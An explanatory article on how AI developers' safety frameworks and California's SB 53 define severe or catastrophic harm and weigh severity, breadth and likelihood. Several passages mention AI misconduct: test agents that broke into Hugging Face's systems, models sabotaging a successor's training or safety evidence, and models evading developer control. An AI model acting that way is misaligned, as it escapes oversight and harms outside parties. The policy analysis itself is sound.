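# How AI safety frameworks define and combine the severity, breadth and likelihood of harm

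## What are intensity, breadth and likelihood, and why keep them apart?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that states which dangerous abilities an AI developer tests its most advanced models for and which safeguards each ability requires. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies began as voluntary, but according to GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for California's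 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Safety frameworks commonly take a conditional form, in which the developer applies safeguards Y if a model can do X. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes a policy under which it is unsafe to train a model with "X level of capabilities" unless "Y risk mitigations" are in place. The hope was that a company with such a policy would try very hard to have the mitigations ready. In a recent case, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a "High" capability,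 and also during development for a "Critical" one.

Anthropic has loosened the link between reaching a capability threshold (the "if") and acting on it (the "then"). For each threshold, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

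A developer has to choose which dangers to cover with a rule of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, considers frameworks most useful for dangers that a model makes much worse, that could do severe harm on a large scale, that have a credible path to happening, and that could take effect immediately or be irreversible. That description mixes three quantities: how badly each victim suffers, how many victims there are, and how probable the harm is. Legislatures, government risk registers and AI incident databases use the same three quantities in different ways.

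### The vocabulary of harm and risk

Safety engineers defined some of these terms long ago. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is the international guide for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, uses the same wording and notes that the French *risque* can also mean the hazard itself.

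Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) uses an ocean crossing to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. The liner is a safeguard, and more safeguards make the risk smaller, though never zero.

Guide 51 does not specify how to combine the components of risk, since a "combination" need not be a multiplication. It also leaves open whether "severity" grows with the number of victims. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, cites a European scale that grades severity by what happens to one person, with four levels that run from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting illness or death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also keeps the number of victims separate. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a risk by its scope (the size of the group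 in danger), its intensity (how badly each member would fare) and its probability, and calls the three together the "magnitude" of the risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses the same three variables but replaces the term "intensity" with "severity".

Because usage varies so much, it is safest to use "severity" only when quoting others. The table gives terms that do not overlap and illustrates them with an invented case in which attackers use an AI model to disrupt a city's water treatment, and residents fall ill for a week.

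| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How badly one affected person suffers, from inconvenience to death | One week of illness |
| Breadth | How many people, organisations or systems the harm reaches | 2,000 people |
| Magnitude | The total harm of an event, which joins intensity and breadth | 2,000 person-weeks of illness |
| Likelihood | The probability that the harm occurs in a stated period, or its expected frequency | 2 in 1,000 per year |
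| Expected harm | The magnitude of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed | 4 person-weeks of illness per year |

The likelihood in the table can't be interpreted without knowing which safeguards are in place. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 5 in 1,000 per year if the model has no safeguards, and 2 in 1,000 with the developer's safeguards. The *inherent risk*, before safeguards, is then 5 in 1,000, and the *residual risk*, which remains after them, is 2 in 1,000. The *marginal risk* is the amount the model adds to the risk that would exist without it. If attackers with no access to the model would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of carrying out the attack, the marginal risk is 4 in 1,000 without safeguards and 1 in 1,000 with them.

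Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, and developers disagree about which to use. In the biological thresholds in force in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compared its models with whatever else was publicly available at the time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline may handicap a careful developer when others release models with weaker protections, and it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the water example, ten developers could each release a model that adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack as it stood the day before. Each release would look minor, but together they would raise that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000.

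Likelihood can mean either frequency or probability. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, a glossary entry, uses "frequency" where Guide 51 uses "probability", which suits an industry with long accident records. Kaplan and Garrick define a frequency as the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability as an expression of how confident someone is. They link the two with a lottery in which a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower. A person can have that degree of confidence about an event that has never happened, which is the case for most of the disasters in frontier safety frameworks. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to base limits on them.

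### What a single figure hides

Expected harm is the usual way of pressing the three quantities into one. For a list of scenarios in which scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* and damage *dᵢ*, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives the formula:

E(d) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

If a scenario has probability *p* and would hurt *N* people, each suffering the same harm *h*, its damage is *N × h*, and it adds *p × N × h* to the total expected harm. Doubling one factor while halving another does not change the product, so someone who sees only the product cannot tell a rare disaster from a frequent minor harm.

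A danger with a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people has the same expected annual toll as one that kills 100 people every year, since 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The intensity is also the same, since every victim dies. But there is about a 90% chance that the rare disaster will not happen in a given decade (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), so an agency that relied on its own records would probably find nothing to worry about, while the steady toll would appear in the first year's statistics. Ten thousand deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals that cope with a hundred spread over a year. A rule that covers only single events with at least 1,000 deaths, for example, would apply to the rare disaster but not to the steady toll.

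A total in dollars also doesn't show how many victims there were or how badly each was harmed. A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of a million people costs $1 billion, and so does a theft of $1 billion from one firm. Losing $1,000 may leave a family without savings unable to pay the rent. A very large company may absorb a $1 billion loss or have insurance against it, while a smaller one would go bankrupt and its employees would lose their jobs.

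Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than probability times consequence, because multiplying the two equates a rare, very damaging scenario with a frequent, mild one. They said a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists each scenario with a description, a probability and a measure of damage, and the whole list is the risk. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst end turns the list into a curve that gives the chance of damage at least as great as any chosen amount. They wrote that a "single number is not a big enough concept", and they thought a single curve was not enough either, because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) also describes risk by the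 probability distribution of outcomes.

Engineers often draw such a curve for deaths, with the number killed along one axis and the chance of exceeding that number along the other. Two axes are enough to separate breadth from likelihood here because the curve counts only deaths, which holds intensity fixed. When victims may suffer more or less, intensity needs a third dimension. Kaplan and Garrick reprinted a table with all three from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail. Each cell gives the probability that an accident on a 1,000-mile shipment would expose at least a given number of people to at least a given dose of radiation. The chance that at least one person would receive at least 1,000,000 mr (thousandths of the radiation unit then in use) was 1.69 in a million. The chance that at least 1,000 people would each receive at least 1,000 mr was 2.63 in a million. The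 minimum number of people multiplied by the minimum dose is one million in both cells, but a dose of 1,000,000 mr is fatal, while 1,000 mr is closer to the dose from a hospital scan.

There is still a good case for the single figure, because someone with one budget and many dangers has to rank them somehow. For the scenarios on the list, the expected value is an exact measure. Halving the rare disaster's probability and halving the steady toll would each save an expected 50 lives a year. If every death counts equally, it is hard to see why a planner should pay more for one than the other.

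That reasoning depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of victims. Bostrom argues that it does not for the worst outcomes, and cites a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With a world population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war also prevents all future generations from existing. If Parfit is right, multiplying intensity by the number of existing people harmed does not give the magnitude of the worst outcomes.

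### Three kinds of threshold

The "if" condition in a framework can be an ability, a scenario or an amount of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares these options for biological weapons.

| Threshold | What triggers action | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model has a specified ability, such as designing new pathogens with pandemic potential on its own | Easier to measure than risk itself | A less direct measure of risk |
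| Outcome-based | The model would contribute to a defined scenario, such as a non-expert creating a bioweapon | Connects abilities to real-world harm | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | The estimated likelihood and severity of a biological harm exceed a stated limit | Measures risk directly | Hard to apply reliably, because future risk is complex and uncertain |

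The Forum's brief also covers compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers can measure that easily, but it is a poor predictor of what the model can do.

A hypothetical developer worried about an engineered outbreak might set a capability threshold at a model that can correct failed laboratory procedures as well as a trained virologist. That rule doesn't include intensity, breadth or likelihood, which the developer considered earlier, when choosing this ability. With an outcome-based threshold, the developer might test whether people with a basic science degree could use the model to obtain and release a known pathogen. The scenario gives a rough idea of intensity and breadth, and the test concerns the model's contribution. With a risk threshold, the developer might act if releasing the model raised the yearly chance of an outbreak with 1,000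 deaths by more than 1 in 10,000. Of the three rules, only this one puts numbers on both magnitude and likelihood.

Most developers use capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve published policies. In biology, they use nearly the same threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources those people have. The word "significantly" leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. The Frontier Model Forum adds that information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Two models that cross the same threshold could therefore lead to very different probabilities of an attack, depending on how hard the laboratory and materials are to get.

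Companies also mix these kinds of threshold in practice. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model reached if its help to low- or medium-resourced actors resulted in additional "expected harm at severe scale". The company called this a capability level, though it used the language of risk, and it gave no figure. Quantitative thresholds remain uncommon, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that even the fuller frameworks that five leading companies had recently published or updated sometimes lack them.

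Developers also apply thresholds at two stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company usually first assesses inherent risk by checking whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then decides whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. At that stage, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, but neither phrase sets a limit on how much risk may remain.

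Two questions follow for every framework, law, risk register and incident database. The first is which kinds of harm it counts, to whom, and above what size. The second is how it combines what it counts. It may multiply, look up a cell in a grid, set several thresholds that a danger must meet at once, or leave the decision to someone's judgment.

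## How do AI companies define severe or catastrophic harm?

Frontier safety frameworks cover only harm above a certain size, which OpenAI and Google call "severe" and Anthropic calls "catastrophic". Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the same economic figure but described the number of people only as "many individuals". Anthropic gives no figure and relies on the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", with a comparison to COVID-19 for one type of weapon. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an upper tier of "severe" harm and a lower tier of "significant" harm, and defines neither word. METR noted in its survey that each company's policy also takes a distinct approach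 to managing risk.

| Text | Word | Intensity | Breadth | Money | Period or single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | "Catastrophic risk" | Death or "severe harm" | "Many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Neither |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Severe harm" | Death or "grave injury" | Thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Neither |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, general footnote | "Catastrophic risk" | No level set | No number, but the examples are global | No sum | Neither |
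| Anthropic, version 3.4, novel weapons | "Catastrophic harm" | As in COVID-19 | As in COVID-19 | As in COVID-19 | "Events", with no period |
| Google, version 3.1, upper tier | "Severe" | No level set | No number | No sum | Neither |
| Google, version 3.1, lower tier | "Significant" | No level set | No number | No sum | Neither |

### OpenAI's figures

In 2023 OpenAI called a risk catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the "severe harm or death of many individuals". This definition included existential risk but was not limited to it. Read literally, the clause about people could cover a bad train crash, because it set almost no lower limit on the number harmed. "Severe harm" could also include financial ruin or persecution.

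OpenAI tightened both parts of that clause in version 2. "Grave injury" is narrower than "severe harm", though the company does not explain whether a lost limb, a month in intensive care or lasting trauma counts. "Thousands" specifies the breadth to within an order of magnitude. Taken literally, the plurals set the minimum at 2,000 people or $200 billion. The dollar threshold has not changed since 2023.

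The "or" between people and money means either is enough. A cyberattack that stopped payment systems for weeks and killed nobody would count if it cost $300 billion, and so would an outbreak that killed 3,000 people at little economic cost. But OpenAI gives no rule for adding the two together, so an attack that killed 900 people and cost $90 billion would meet neither minimum, though it would reach 45% of each.

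The other "or", between death and grave injury, seems instead to combine both groups of victims into one count. An attack with 1,200 deaths and 1,200 grave injuries would then have 2,400 victims and pass the threshold. Deaths and grave injuries count equally, and lesser injuries are not counted. If a contaminated water supply made ten million people ill for a week, the harm could reach the threshold only through its cost. At $1,000 per person in lost work and medical care, that would be $10 billion, a twentieth of the cost threshold.

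Widespread small losses therefore rarely qualify. A fraud that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to reach $200 billion. If OpenAI meant the two floors to be equally bad, it was treating one death or grave injury as equivalent to about $100 million of damage ($200 billion ÷ 2,000). OpenAI has not said that the floors are equally bad, and it may just have chosen two round numbers.

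Neither version of the definition sets a time period or requires a single event. Suppose that criminals used a model in 500 separate attacks over five years and killed five people in each. The combined 2,500 deaths would be above the floor, but each attack counted separately would be far below it. Some wording elsewhere in version 2 suggests that OpenAI would add the deaths together. OpenAI watches for a model's ability to survive, copy itself and commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. It also associates its High biological threshold with a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents, and for the High cybersecurity threshold it mentions a greater volume of existing kinds of cyberattack.

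OpenAI sets capability thresholds for a danger only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that the harm would be severe. There must also be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and a way to test for the relevant abilities. Nobody must be able to cause the harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. Finally, people must either feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed these conditions. Unlike the definition of severe harm, the last condition depends partly on how quickly people feel the harm. A slow harm that governments could correct would fail this condition even if it cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A gradual loss of jobs to AI might be an example.

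The figures are also minimums, with no higher levels above them. OpenAI estimates that a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the top US category of bioterrorism agents could cause millions of deaths. That is about a thousand times the minimum, but the framework uses the same word for both. A model moves from the High to the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", even if the number of potential victims is no larger.

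### Persuasion and the edge of the definition

The treatment of persuasion shows how much can depend on the wording of these definitions. In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. The worst case was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy. These harms are serious but hard to express in deaths or dollars.

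Version 2 has no persuasion category. OpenAI announced the new text in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company explained that the framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. Persuasion may also fail the test of immediate or irremediable harm. thezvi found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society as a whole has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from responding too.

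One company dropped persuasion because it did not meet its criteria, but the other two treated it differently. Google has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory. A model crosses it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google does not define "severe". In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments. Its reason was unrelated to the size of the harm: it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

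### Has the 2026 rewrite changed the definition?

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were by then approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that dates mostly from 2023. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted to bring together its safeguards for training and release and better reflect the abilities of future models. It did not mention the definition of severe harm.

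Two weeks later, OpenAI assessed its Astra model under the existing framework and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, monitors their internal use and guards against misuse after release. OpenAI seems not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 definition still stands. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately defines "systemic risk" for legal compliance.

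### Anthropic's plain meaning

"Catastrophic" has been the central word in Anthropic's policy since 2023. Anthropic describes the first version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 2.2 applied that commitment through capability thresholds, but the table of thresholds gives no figure for deaths or damage. The lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As worded, it covered any such weapon, regardless of how many people the weapon could kill.

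The corresponding threshold in version 3.4 is narrower, covering only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic moved the word "catastrophic" from the policy's general purpose into the threshold, so whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on what the word means.

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" refers "generally" to the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its "plain meaning" and does not adopt a definition from any statute. It addresses specific legal thresholds, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

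These examples describe something much worse than OpenAI's floor. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, which is enough to meet OpenAI's definition. They did not threaten humanity's survival, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the wars and security measures that followed fundamentally destabilised global systems. But the examples follow the words "such as", so they do not set a minimum. Anthropic probably means something smaller in its lower weapons threshold, since it is hard to see how a few people with undergraduate degrees and a known chemical agent could endanger the whole world.

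Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. Its threshold for them covers a model that could stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. In a second footnote, Anthropic says these weapons could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. This is the only place where the policy ties a catastrophic harm to a known amount of damage.

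COVID-19 killed millions of people, so Anthropic's comparison sets a standard roughly a thousand times higher than "thousands". A new pathogen that could kill 50,000 people would be well above OpenAI's minimum and far below the pandemic. The comparison also combines intensity and breadth in an unusual way, because most people who caught the virus recovered and much of the damage came from lost work, closed schools and overloaded hospitals. Anthropic does not say which of these consequences a weapon would have to match. Even the death toll depends on whether one counts confirmed deaths or uses the larger estimates of excess deaths. A pandemic does show that one event can cause harm over several years, which OpenAI's definition does not address.

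Anthropic defines the amount of harm with words and a comparison, but it uses numbers to describe attackers, experts and the model's abilities. The well-funded team in the novel weapons threshold might have millions of dollars, and the specialists whom the model replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide. One test for automated AI research is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and another is whether AI progress has doubled in speed.

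### Google's two tiers

Google's framework sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous abilities. A model at a "Critical Capability Level" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. A model at a "Tracked Capability Level" may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google added the lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in April 2026, when it also added a glossary to the framework.

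The glossary defines both kinds of threshold and terms such as "safety case" and "low-risk external deployments", but not "severe" or "significant". A critical level is one at which a model could lead to severe harm, and the best evidence of what Google considers severe is the list of critical levels, so the definition is nearly circular.

For weapons, both tiers concern help to attackers with low to medium resources in certain "reference scenarios", which the framework does not describe. The tiers differ mainly in the size of the harm, which is significant at the lower tier and severe at the upper. The text leaves unclear which tier would apply to a model that could help such attackers make a nerve agent and kill 400 people in a stadium. The classification matters because only a model at the upper tier needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

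Google considers how fast a harm would develop and whether anyone could stop it when recommending how well developers should protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it doesn't use these considerations to define "severe". It worries that defences against some of these weapons would be hard to build. It is less worried about manipulation, because the harm would come more slowly and society has ways to defend itself. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences and social adaptation to help. Google uses another undefined standard to decide when to tell governments about a model. It aims to share information if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

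### Harm that nobody can count yet

All three companies also cover the ability to speed up AI research, which would not directly kill anyone or destroy property. OpenAI is concerned that a large acceleration could produce new abilities and risks faster than its oversight could identify them, and that people could lose control of the system. Google says models with this ability could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Anthropic mentions threats to international security and rapid disruptions to the global balance of power.

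Anthropic goes furthest in separating this type of danger from direct injury. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, through sabotage, permanently and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether the successor is safe. The immediate damage would be the increase in likelihood. If sabotage raised the chance of a disaster with a billion deaths from 1% to 2%, the expected number of deaths would rise by 10 million before anyone had been hurt.

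OpenAI's definition does not fit self-improvement easily. Its figures describe the harm from an eventual disaster, whereas the self-improvement threshold describes a condition that would make many disasters more likely. OpenAI can still argue that self-improvement could plausibly lead to severe harm, but it cannot estimate the number of victims as it could for a particular pathogen. The figures therefore do much less to limit which dangers qualify in this case.

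### Reasons for a high bar

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic argued that strict safeguards for the most dangerous models and more flexibility for the rest would protect people without holding back innovation unnecessarily. Anthropic's separate usage policy deals with misinformation, incitement to violence and fraud.

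One practical reason for this division is that testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes scarce experts, and a company that applied the same procedure to every possible harm would probably do it badly. However, the strongest promises then apply only to harms above the threshold. OpenAI commits to withholding a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but its framework sets no such condition for a danger that could kill 500 people, which falls under its other policies.

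Small harms can also be early signs of larger ones. Agents running a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was far below hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the breach and early evidence about Astra's abilities. It also concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This response was sensible, though the size of the harm alone would not have shown that it was needed.

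### Can outsiders check a bar without a number?

Neither Anthropic nor Google directly explains why it puts no figure on harm. Anthropic says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that this "creates a challenge", because companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Google says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its own assessments will often be partly subjective.

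Outsiders cannot show that a company has misapplied an undefined bar. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help someone release poison gas in a crowded station and kill 3,000 people, but decides that this would not be catastrophic. Under OpenAI's definition, a critic could point to the word "thousands" and say that the developer was wrong. Under Anthropic's general footnote or Google's glossary, the critic could only disagree. The developer could also change its private standard from one model to the next without changing the text of its policy.

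Defining severe harm with a number solves only part of this problem, as the Astra assessment shows. OpenAI decided that the model had reached the Critical threshold after it scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks and, in expert-led trials, defeated the protections of a browser and an operating system. The published evidence covers what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, but includes no estimate of deaths or financial losses. OpenAI had used its definition of severe harm earlier, when it decided to set a threshold for cybersecurity.

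OpenAI sets no figure for the later judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered version 2 better than the beta but "underspecified", and said its sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure the company had to be that they worked. On that view, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because OpenAI's figures for deaths and damage let an outsider check whether a scenario is large enough to count, but not whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

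Anthropic relies more on outside judgment. Its policy calls for regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine any report that covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public version. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their view of the reasoning and the overall level of risk. They could catch a poor argument that would satisfy any numerical definition. But two reviewers who understood "catastrophic" differently could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either misreading the policy.

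Companies could reduce that disagreement, without inventing a precise limit, by adding comparisons like the one in the COVID-19 footnote. Anthropic could add one to its lower weapons threshold, and Google could add one to each of its tiers. The 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people, is a possible comparison for chemical weapons. Reviewers would still argue about whether a particular scenario was as bad as Bhopal, but they would be judging it against the same event.

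## What bars do laws set?

American state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than OpenAI does. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three states define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The European Union instead regulates "systemic risk", which it defines without a minimum number of victims. Anthropic keeps legal definitions out of its main policy, while OpenAI has written a second framework for them and so uses two thresholds.

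### California's definition, phrase by phrase

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence.

| Phrase in SB 53 | What it carries | What it settles |
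|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Likelihood | No probability and no period |
| "Materially contribute to" | Causation | The model need not be the only cause |
| "Death of, or serious injury to" | Intensity | Minor injuries do not count |
| "More than 50 people" | Breadth | At least 51 victims, dead and injured together |
| More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Magnitude | A total, however many people bear it |
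| "A single incident" | A limit on breadth | Victims of separate events do not add up |
| A list of three kinds of conduct | Type of danger | Other ways of causing the same harm do not count |

The act's wording is vaguest on likelihood, and it does not define "foreseeable" or "material". A court would probably take "foreseeable" to mean something a reasonable developer could anticipate, and "material" to mean a risk big enough to matter. On that reading, whether a risk is material may depend on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 might be material if a million people could die but not if 51 could.

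"Materially contribute" concerns the model's share in causing the harm. A developer could argue that the contribution was immaterial if the model only edited a chemist's notes on a synthesis, but could hardly argue this if the model supplied the one step the chemist didn't know.

The act's wording on the intensity of harm is inconsistent. It uses "serious injury" in this definition, "serious physical injury" in its rule on urgent reports and "bodily injury" in its list of reportable incidents. A lawyer could argue from this difference that "serious injury" includes lasting psychological harm. In the hypothetical attack on a city's water supply, 2,000 people fell ill for a week, about forty times the required number of victims, but perhaps none of them was seriously injured.

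The money clause covers tangible and intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency would count, but it is narrower than the "economic damage" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the hypothetical $300 billion attack on payment systems, much of the loss would be shops' missed sales and workers' lost wages, which a court might not regard as damaged or lost property. The legal minimum is about 0.5% of OpenAI's $200 billion, but the two amounts cover different kinds of loss.

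The words "a single incident" mean that one event must meet the threshold alone. The 500 small attacks in the earlier example would not meet it, although together they killed 2,500 people. But the act does not define an incident. The release of a contagious pathogen is presumably one incident even if the deaths continue for a year. It is less clear whether a computer worm that damages 10,000 companies causes one incident or 10,000, and the answer could determine whether a $2 billion loss counts.

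The conduct on the list is also a requirement in its own right. The model must do at least one of these:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

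Under SB 53, the harm must arise from an incident that involves specified conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, so the law requires both the harm and the conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the conduct as an alternative to the casualty figure, which implies that such help would be enough on its own.

The list excludes many harms. If criminals used a model to write malware, directed each step of an attack on a hospital network themselves, and caused 60 deaths, the harm would be broad and severe enough to qualify. The cyberattack clause would still not cover it, because a human was in charge. The definition would also not cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 60 patients, since an unintentional error is neither murder nor assault.

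Another exclusion sets the baseline for marginal risk. A developer does not have to count the risk from information its model provides if the public can already get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many uses). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help. This prevents part of the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum. However, once somebody posts a model's output on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the public now has another source. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not obviously apply to a model that carries out an attack itself.

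SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The figures in the law's definition of catastrophic risk determine which dangers a framework must cover, but the definition doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The law also sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so developers choose the thresholds and the level of protection themselves.

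During drafting, the bar fell from more than 100 victims to more than 50, according to two California State Assembly committee analyses, while the bar for property damage stayed at $1 billion. If legislators meant the two harms to be equally bad, they were equating one victim with about $10 million of property damage at first and about $20 million later. The same calculation for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives $100 million. Probably nobody did this calculation. The figures may also stay the same for a long time. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must reassess every year which models and companies the act should cover, but it doesn't have to reassess the definition of catastrophic risk. Inflation will gradually lower the $1 billion bar in real terms.

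### New York's bar before and after the amendment

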